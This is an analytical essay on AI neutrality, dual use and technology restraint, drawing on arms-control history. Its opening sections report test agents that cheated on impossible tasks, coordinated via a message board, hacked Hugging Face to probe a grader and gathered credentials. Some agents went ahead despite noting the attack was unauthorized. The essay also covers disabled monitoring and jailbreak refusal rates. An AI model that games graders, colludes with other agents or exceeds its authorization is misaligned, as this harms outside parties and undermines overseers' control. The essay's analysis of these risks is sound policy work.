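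The agents were trying to pass the test. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw could not be used to reach the hidden data. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and soon worked out how to produce the data without breaking into anything. But they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that grader. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the data and passed.

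OpenAI had asked for hacking, so the hacking alone is weak evidence. But it had not asked the agents to communicate, reach the internet or attack another company. Many of them recognised this in their chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another stopped because its task did not include attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

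Whether this amounts to agency in Danaher's sense depends on how much it takes to have a preference. The agents plainly chose their own means, but it is less clear that they had their own ends, since most of what they did served a goal OpenAI had given them. The best evidence for new ends is that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. Others ran experiments that helped the group but were likely to ruin their own chances. OpenAI believes that part of this behavior carried over from training models to cooperate in other settings.

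The attacking agents' written reasoning also calls for some caution. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it. They found that these agents sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view, which may have made the attackers look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. But the case against neutrality rests on the fact that no person decided to attack Hugging Face, and it doesn't depend on what the agents felt or wanted.

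### Retraining, human error and defective tools

A defender of neutrality can rightly reply that **weights can be retrained to other ends**, so they have no permanent purpose. After the attack, for example, OpenAI began training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. But a model keeps its dispositions until someone changes them, just as a bayonet is suited to killing until someone grinds it into a butter knife. Most users of closed models cannot retrain them at all. Those who can retrain a model must first notice a problem, and a slight bias towards the model's maker is easy to miss. Retraining may also have side effects, as training GPT-4o on insecure code did.

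The defender can also say that **people set the agents up**, and the evidence for this is strong. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during such tests by more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its existing system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. One team had noticed agents leaving messages as early as May. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced a security alert to agents using a message board and decided that the test didn't need to stop.

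All this makes OpenAI responsible for the attack, but it doesn't mean OpenAI chose it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A hundredfold drop doesn't bring the rate to zero, and a company that runs tens of thousands of agents will see rare behaviour fairly often.

One could still defend neutrality by appealing to ignorance, because the version of the thesis that Morrow attacked makes an exception for harm that people did not foresee. His example was thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects. The attack on Hugging Face is arguably a similar case. Danaher worried that the exception makes neutrality too easy to establish, and the attack supports his worry. If a technology is neutral whenever its owners fail to foresee the harm, its neutrality is no reason to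 feel safe when the right people own it.

The best reply is that **a misbehaving tool is a defective tool**. If a car's brakes fail, we blame the manufacturer and repair the car, without concluding that the car has bad values. OpenAI's response looks similar, since it found causes in its training and safeguards and began correcting them. The comparison also helps counter talk of "rogue" AI, which can suggest that nothing could have been done.

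But the comparison with a defective tool is limited. Most defects make a tool worse at its job, whereas these agents were dangerous partly because they had the persistence and skill that developers want, which helped them get past the barriers. They also looked for ways around the barriers, which failed brakes don't do. And they may not have malfunctioned by the standard of their training, which had rewarded cheating highly.

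More importantly, anyone who makes this reply gives up the part of the neutrality thesis that the race argument relies on. Defective brakes can kill a careful driver with good intentions. If AI agents can be defective in this way, it matters how well their developers understand them, not only who owns them or what the owners want.

### Whose hands, and whose methods

Some of the harm AI could do depends on who uses it. A jailbroken model that helps with a cyberattack does little damage until someone wants to attack. For this kind of harm, people who make the race argument are right to ask who will have the technology. Bias towards a model's maker can be treated the same way, although the important question there is who built the model.

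Other harm can arise whoever builds the system, because it comes from methods that all the leading developers use. Reward hacking is one example, since both American and Chinese companies train models by rewarding them. The misbehaviour that spread from insecure code also appeared in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Nature Asia. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the one at OpenAI, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

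This is good evidence that such failures are not limited to one company or country, but it does not show that they are equally likely everywhere. In OpenAI's later tests, agents with ordinary safeguards attacked far less often, so a careful builder can greatly reduce the risk. People who want the United States to stay ahead can therefore argue that American companies would be more careful than Chinese ones.

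That is a claim about how companies behave. Being an American company did not make OpenAI switch on its monitoring in July, so the claim needs evidence about companies' testing, monitoring and willingness to stop when something looks wrong.

The same system can also be dangerous in both ways. OpenAI warns that other models, including open-weight ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did, and that people may then use them for deliberate attacks.

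## What does dual use mean for AI, and does it make restriction harder?

An AI agent that can break into a company's computers could also show the company which security holes to close. This makes it a dual-use technology, meaning one with both harmful and beneficial uses. Some people conclude that such a technology must be neutral, or that nobody can restrict its harmful uses without losing the beneficial ones.

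In arms control, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. In debates about AI and biology, "dual use" often means that the same thing can help or harm. Whether a use is military doesn't determine whether it is harmful. An army that shoots down a missile aimed at a city is using military technology to protect people, while a scammer who imitates someone's voice over the phone is using civilian technology to do harm.

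Neither meaning implies neutrality. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe write in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. Even artillery has a civilian use, avalanche control, but that doesn't mean it favours war and civilian use equally. A technology is dual-use if it has both kinds of use, however common, easy or serious each one is. The term doesn't cover harm that no user chose, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

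### Why some dual-use technologies resist agreements

Every modern arms-control agreement has limited something with at least a little civilian use, so dual use can't by itself make agreements impossible. Vaynman and Volpe explain why some agreements succeed and others fail as a problem of information. Each party has to learn enough about the other to notice cheating, but also fears that foreign inspectors will learn too much and use what they see to plan an attack or copy an industry.

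How much inspectors need to see depends on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by what the technology looks like, whether both versions come from the same designs and factories, whether people deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship's heavy armour and large guns make it easy to tell from a cargo ship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. Each country's intelligence services could watch the others' shipyards instead.

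How much sensitive information inspections would expose depends on integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology and how cheaply they can adopt more of it. Suppose two countries ban armed drones but allow unarmed ones. An inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for weapons will also see trade secrets and learn how many military drones the country could build in a war.

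An agreement is usually still possible when only one of these difficulties is present. If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but it has few uses overall, states can accept close inspection because inspectors would learn little else. If the technology is widely used but its military uses are easy to identify, states can monitor it from a distance. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", because an agreement would require inspections too intrusive for states to tolerate.

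They applied this scheme to 24 technologies, some of which changed over time. The table gives their judgements on three of these technologies and their forecast for AI.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | Military / civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | With difficulty | Low / low | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, 1915–1953 | With difficulty | Low / low | Agreement on a narrow range of activities |
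| Biological, 1953–2020 | With difficulty | Low / high | Ban without verification |
| Space, 1957–1970 | Easily | Low / low | Agreement that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| Space, 1970–2020 | With difficulty | High / high | Proposals, but no agreement |
| AI (forecast) | With difficulty | High / high | No effective agreement expected |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Satellites may find the plant, but somebody has to go inside to learn what it is doing. States let inspectors in partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they mentioned no risk to the rest of their defences. They also saw an advantage, since the inspectors could assure Moscow that West Germany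 wasn't secretly building a bomb.

By contrast, military and civilian uses of space technology became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did few things, and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, the United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian, and three rounds of talks failed. Closer inspection might have settled such disputes, but by then armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and the Reagan administration thought that inspections would disclose too much.

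Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the Americans proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both. The Soviets refused. Then both countries began to put their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets stayed on large open pads. By the arms talks of the 1970s, the Americans no longer asked for inspections.

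The scheme fits these cases well, but only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and two of them support it less strongly than the others. States banned biological weapons, though without a way to check compliance. States have no agreement on motor vehicles, but Vaynman and Volpe's summary lists no failed proposal for one, so perhaps no government wanted one.

### AI models and the chips they run on

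Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. An outsider can't tell what an AI system is for without examining its inner workings, and a state would refuse to allow that because its other weapons and its companies' products may use the same methods. They call these challenges "insurmountable".

The forecast is plausible for an agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. A language model that summarises company reports may need only new instructions to summarise intelligence reports, so the conversion could take minutes. But pacing doesn't have to depend on the distinction between military and civilian AI. If two countries capped the compute for every new model, inspectors would need to tell large training runs from other computing, which might be easier than finding out whether a model was going to write advertisements or plan air strikes.

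Such a cap would also slow civilian AI, which a purely military ban tries to avoid. Integration therefore supports the case against slowing here. Unlike a limit on long-range missiles, a general slowdown in AI may also slow a country's medical research and software industry, and a weaker economy can eventually mean weaker armed forces.

People can copy a model, but chips are physical objects that a government can count, and they use electricity wherever they run. Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors out of their study because a chip is only a component of a weapon. They say that most of the technologies they excluded would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. This is surely true of AI chips, since the same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system. But a government can limit the number of chips without knowing what each one will be used for, as it does with export controls.

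The inspection problem also arises between states. A government that slows its own companies doesn't have to show anything to a foreign inspector, and its own regulator can demand access to models and data centres by law. Dual use therefore makes a treaty harder to verify without making a unilateral slowdown harder to enforce. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, an agreement is harder to carry out than a unilateral slowdown, which is awkward for people who oppose slowing alone but say they would support an agreement.

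For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of capabilities. States could agree, for example, not to attack each other's hospitals with AI, and then monitor attacks rather than models. They admit that states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Such rules suit deliberate attacks better than accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but they could give governments a reason to supervise their companies more closely.

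### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of an AI ability that can help or harm. Repairing a flaw in a program and breaking in through it both require finding it first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' ability to attack by having them try to take over simulated computer networks called cyber ranges.

One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

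AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

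AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human team was defending the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

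These tests show that models have become much better at attacking. They can't show whether attackers gain more than defenders, because AISI did not test how well the same models defend a network. A company could also pay $168 to have a model attack its own systems, then fix the flaws it found. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example of this defensive use. While OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra's ability to exploit flaws in browser software, the model found and exploited two that nobody had known about. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

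OpenAI also tried to separate the two uses by controlling who gets which abilities. It planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says that the public version, at its release, could review code for security problems but blocked requests to create exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw.

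A company can restrict a dual-use ability without abandoning it, though the restriction will miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones. In OpenAI's tests with prompts written to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. It also expected the safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work, including defensive work, because a request to test one's own network can look much like a request to attack somebody else's.

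### Attack, defence and the time between them

The offence-defence balance compares how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to defend. If a little money spent on attack can overcome a lot spent on defence, the balance favours offence. Vaynman and Volpe take a related idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, that states cooperate more easily when they can tell offensive from defensive forces. In cybersecurity they often can't, since a team that looks for flaws may intend to fix or exploit them.

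Whether a technology favors attackers or defenders depends largely on who gets it first and how fast they act. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new model can find 80 of them. If attackers get the model first, they have 80 ways in. If the program's owner gets it first and repairs all 80, attackers who later use the same model find nothing. But if the owner has repaired only 79, the remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker to get in. The contest starts again when a better model can find 95 flaws or an update adds new ones.

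In this example, AI could favour attackers for a while and defenders later. A mature program that its owner has checked with every available model may be safer than any program was before AI. But to reach that point, defenders must repair flaws as fast as models find them. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline any old systems they can't repair. If an organisation still depends on such systems, a model that finds flaws helps its attackers more than it helps the organisation.

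Restricted access gives defenders a head start until attackers get a similar model elsewhere. In July 2026 AISI found that an open-weight model trailed frontier models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Attackers can remove the safeguards from such a model. A few months may be long enough for a large software company to check its main products, but some of the hospitals and councils that use those products will probably take longer to install the repairs.

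Some attackers are already using AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Successful attacks are easier to count than attacks AI helped prevent, so news reports are a poor guide to whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Timing matters more in deciding whether to slow down than the fact that AI can help both attackers and defenders. Pausing the release of stronger models gives defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities that current models can find. If a rival releases an equally strong model during the pause, defenders lose that time and may also lack the best tools. Delaying general release while letting trusted defenders use the model avoids part of this problem.

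### What AI adds for a novice in a laboratory

The methods for making a virus in a laboratory are useful in medicine, but some people fear that AI could teach them to someone who wants to start an epidemic. Laboratory work in biology takes physical skill as well as information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with such work.

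They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

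Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), and so did five without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Participants with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, more than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

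The result is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show they made no difference. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

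Participants used the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Those models are more than a year old, and AISI's tests show that AI capabilities can change a lot in a few months, at least in hacking. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a current model, and it did not test what AI adds for a trained biologist. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, so in that respect participants had an easier task than a terrorist would.

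Biology and hacking are dual-use in the same sense, but governments have more ways to restrict misuse in biology. A model can carry out a cyberattack through a computer, whereas a biological attack still requires someone to grow the cells, so governments can control laboratories and materials as well as models. Recovery is slower in biology, however. A company can send a software repair to millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine against a new virus needs testing, manufacture and people willing to take it. If AI does come to help attackers in biology, defenders may need a much longer head start than they do in cybersecurity.

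### Who decides which uses to allow

Unlike a knife-maker, a company that sells access to a closed model keeps some control over how it is used after the sale. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how far this control extends.

Anthropic accepted lawful military use of its model Claude, except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department wanted access without these limits. TechRadar reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to meet its needs. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede".

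On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was directing the Department to apply the label. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that months of negotiations had reached an impasse over the two exceptions. Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. In a further statement the following week, Anthropic wrote that operational decisions were "the role of the military" and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

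A maker can therefore refuse to supply its model for a particular use, but it can't stop a government from buying from another company, and the government can penalize the maker for refusing. Such a restriction works best when no competitor offers a model nearly as good. A developer of open-weight models has even less control over how people use them.

A reasonable defense of the Department's position is that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful uses of a weapon or tool a country needs. But existing law may not anticipate what AI makes easy. Mass surveillance once required many people to read and listen, which limited it even where the law did not.

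The race argument usually treats control of AI as a contest between countries. In this dispute, both parties were American and they disagreed about a use of AI against Americans, so an American lead over China would not have settled it.

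## Have technologies spread whenever a country held back?

The belief that AI will spread whatever one country does draws heavily on the history of weapons. In October 1945 the physicist Edward Teller, who later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". He thought people could only delay it by some years.

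A single counterexample would refute the claim that all powerful technologies spread, but someone making the race argument can drop that claim and argue only that AI will spread. A good test of whether slowing down alone is futile would be a case in which a leading country gave up something valuable while a rival was able to continue. Such cases are rare, so both sides often rely on cases that fit this test less well.

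### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, the US government had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against it on 30 October. Six of the eight members present went further and signed an annex saying that "a super bomb should never be produced", words that a lawyer read back to Oppenheimer at a later hearing reproduced in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to promise not to build it either.

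The six answered the race argument by writing that American work on the hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. President Harry Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device, Mike, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb on 12 August 1953.

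The Soviets would almost certainly have pursued the bomb anyway. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, in June 1948 a team that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov began studying whether it was feasible. That was more than a year before Oppenheimer's committee met. Sakharov, who later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued in either case.

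It is less clear how soon they would have succeeded. Their 1953 bomb had a simpler design than Mike and yielded about 400 kilotons, while Mike yielded more than 10,000. The Soviets did not test a bomb of Mike's type, in which an atomic explosion compresses separate fusion fuel, until November 1955. Nobody outside the Russian archives knows for certain how they arrived at that design, and *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, in Scientific American, offers only circumstantial evidence. They may have worked it out alone or learned something from spies or from the American tests.

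The government declassified most of the committee's report in 1974. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. He thought that if the United States had followed the committee's advice, it would most probably still have been first to explode a bomb like Mike, and the Soviets would have found the better design only after seeing that explosion. The Americans would not have been defenceless in the meantime, because in November 1952 they also tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than the Soviet hydrogen bomb of the following year.

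York's argument is weaker if the Soviets devised the better bomb without American help. The United States also did not hold back in 1950, so this case can't show what would have happened if it had. It does show that whether the leader can safely wait depends not only on a rival's determination to build something, but also on how far behind the rival is and what else the leader has to defend itself with.

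### Biological weapons

The United States held back on biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them, ordered the American stocks destroyed and limited further research to defence. The Soviet Union made no such promise at the time, but in 1972 it signed an international convention that banned these weapons without providing for inspections.

Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but concealed a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat and did not admit to the programme until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives Soviet biological research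 as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best case in modern history for people who say that rivals exploit restraint. After the United States renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then built more than ever.

But the United States lost little by its restraint. Its officials already considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons also cost far less than nuclear ones, so they would have helped poor countries threaten rich ones, which gave the United States good reason to want nobody to develop them. The Soviet Union didn't gain much that anyone has been able to identify, partly because a country can't deter its enemies with a weapon it claims not to have.

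The Americans also failed to convince the Soviets, their main rival, that they had given up biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding a programme of its own until he visited its former weapons sites in 1991. Nixon's decision was public and genuine, but Soviet officials had no way to check it and could easily assume that the Americans were cheating too.

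Renouncing advanced AI could put a country at a greater disadvantage than renouncing biological weapons did. If AI turns out to be as useful in war as its supporters expect, a rival that cheated would gain far more from it than the Soviets gained from anthrax.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the warning to a secret memorandum in which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and South Africa built bombs later, while the other four never built any.

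Many experts at the time expected any country that could build the bomb to do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to build one had yet resisted the temptation, though only four countries had tested a bomb by then. McNamara's estimates gave reason to doubt this assumption. He thought Canada could test a bomb within one or two years and India only within four or five, but he rated Canada's motivation "very low" and India's as dependent on China. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and India in 1974, but Canada has never tested one.

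*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them started one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

In *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, published in Asterisk, Carl Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Alliances reduced the benefits, because a country under American or Soviet protection had less need of its own weapons. Export controls, sanctions and the threat of military attack made acquiring them harder and riskier. Robichaud thinks a widespread belief that respectable countries don't acquire nuclear weapons may have mattered even more. At a symposium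 covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed said that Sweden and Switzerland had stopped early because of the expense.

Kennedy's number was wrong, but his prediction was conditional. RealClearWorld's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (2021) quotes him as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful" in negotiating a test ban. Governments then worked for decades to prevent this. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) calls the belief that nuclear power would spread the bomb partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because the fear led other governments to watch countries with nuclear power closely and threaten them with sanctions, and so fewer of those countries built weapons. By the same reasoning, people who consider the spread of AI inevitable may make it more likely, since they see no point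 in limiting it.

Nuclear weapons are a strong counterexample to the claim that technologies inevitably spread, but a much weaker argument for slowing down unilaterally, because most of the countries that held back were not the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed others to give up the bomb while expanding their own arsenals, and when the Cold War ended they still had about 57,000 warheads aimed at each other. Sweden could rely on its distance from the front line and on likely Western help, but the United States has no stronger ally to protect it if it falls behind in AI.

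The restraint may not last, either. Great Decisions (2026), a yearly guide to foreign policy, says countries keep it up only as long as they feel safer that way. Tytti Erasto of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told DW that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Weapons that countries gave back

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. According to Lavoy, it began a crash programme in 1973 and had produced six bombs by the time its government ended the programme in 1989. It then dismantled the bombs and the equipment used to make them.

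By then the bombs had become more of a burden than a protection. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to restore the country's relations with the world. Some people suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by Nelson Mandela's party. None of South Africa's neighbours had a bomb or was close to building one, so it had no nuclear rival that could take advantage of its disarmament.

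The United States did have such a rival when President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that it would destroy all its short-range nuclear weapons based on land and remove the ones on its ships. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for a treaty. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar withdrawals. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without agreeing on any inspections, though American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises.

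Of the cases here, this one best fits the hope that a rival will follow a good example, but the circumstances were unusual. A month earlier a group of Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and both governments had reason to fear losing track of small nuclear weapons scattered across a disintegrating country. The Soviet military alliance in eastern Europe had also dissolved, so the Americans no longer needed nuclear artillery to stop Soviet tanks in Germany. Each side kept thousands of long-range weapons that could destroy the other. Bush could risk going first because he would have lost little if Gorbachev had refused, and Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree.

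### Cloned and edited children

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and many people expected cloned humans to follow. Thirty years later nobody has shown that one exists. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the international declarations against it, from UNESCO in 1997 and the United Nations in 2005, aren't binding. Technical difficulty explains part of the delay, but probably a smaller part since 2018, when Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys.

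Scientists had a similar understanding that nobody should edit the genes of an embryo and let it develop into a child. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had altered a gene in embryos that became twin girls, to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then tightened its laws, and no other country tried to overtake it in producing edited babies.

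The case shows that a rule can survive a violation. But governments had little to gain from what this rule restrained, since a few cloned or edited children don't make a country more powerful. Most parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can also have their embryos tested instead. AI differs in another way, according to AI Impacts, because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. If so, a rule that nearly everyone obeys would not be enough.

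### Who can afford it, and who can use it

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly at all. His "adoption-capacity theory" is that this depends on how much money an innovation takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An innovation tends to cost less if civilian businesses want the same technology. The organisational change is large if an armed force has to rethink its main task or promote a new kind of officer over its existing elite.

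The theory predicts that rich states will adopt innovations that are expensive but easy to fit into existing forces. Horowitz puts nuclear weapons in this category and thinks they have become more accessible as knowledge has spread and costs have fallen. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change a great deal. Older organisations such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, whereas al-Qaeda did.

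Aircraft carriers are difficult in both respects. Britain invented them in 1918, but its navy was proud of its battleships and at first used carrier planes mainly to spot targets for the battleships. The Americans and the Japanese saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield for launching attacks. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most countries never tried, and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against carriers.

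It is hard to measure in advance how much an organisation must change to adopt a technology, which makes Horowitz's theory harder to test. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected that he uses a terrorist group's age to judge how rigid it is, when its size might be a better guide.

Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, with narrow systems in mind, such as programs that recognise objects in drone footage. He expected AI to spread fast, and being first to bring little lasting advantage, if companies drive progress and armies can use much the same software. He expected the leaders to keep their advantage for longer if the best military systems come from secret defence research, or take more computing power to train than most countries can afford.

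Today's frontier models have features of both futures. They are commercial products, but training them is so expensive that few companies can do it. Once a model is trained, others can run it far more cheaply. The theory therefore suggests that few countries will create such models and many will use them, but that owning a good model won't be enough to make full use of it. *Engines of power*, a study of how electricity changed warfare, notes that the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904, but that the country's electrical industry was too weak to make full use of electrification.

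In an AI race, a Chinese model as good as the best American one would not automatically make China's army as effective as America's. But the United States could also invent something that others learn to use better, as the Royal Navy did with aircraft carriers.

The theory also helps explain why AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, and that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have brought large numbers of them into China, and better software can partly make up for worse chips. They write that a government that restricts chips gains only "a window of time" and has to decide how to use it. They add that even an old nuclear bomb makes a country a nuclear power,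 whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so a country with last year's model has something useful but may be at a disadvantage against one with this year's.

### Counting technologies that nobody built

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that restraint is more common than people think. He lists projects that governments gave up and most people have never heard of: weapons that spread radioactive dust, nuclear-powered aircraft, American attempts to control the weather in Vietnam, and a bomb of Teller's that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. His longer list has about 160 candidates, though he says that many need much more investigation.

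People forget the weapons that never appeared, so they may well underestimate restraint. Even when they know about an abandoned project, they may assume it could never have worked. Maas accepts that many projects ended because they seemed too expensive or unlikely to succeed, or because officials quarrelled. He thinks fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure were decisive in only a few.

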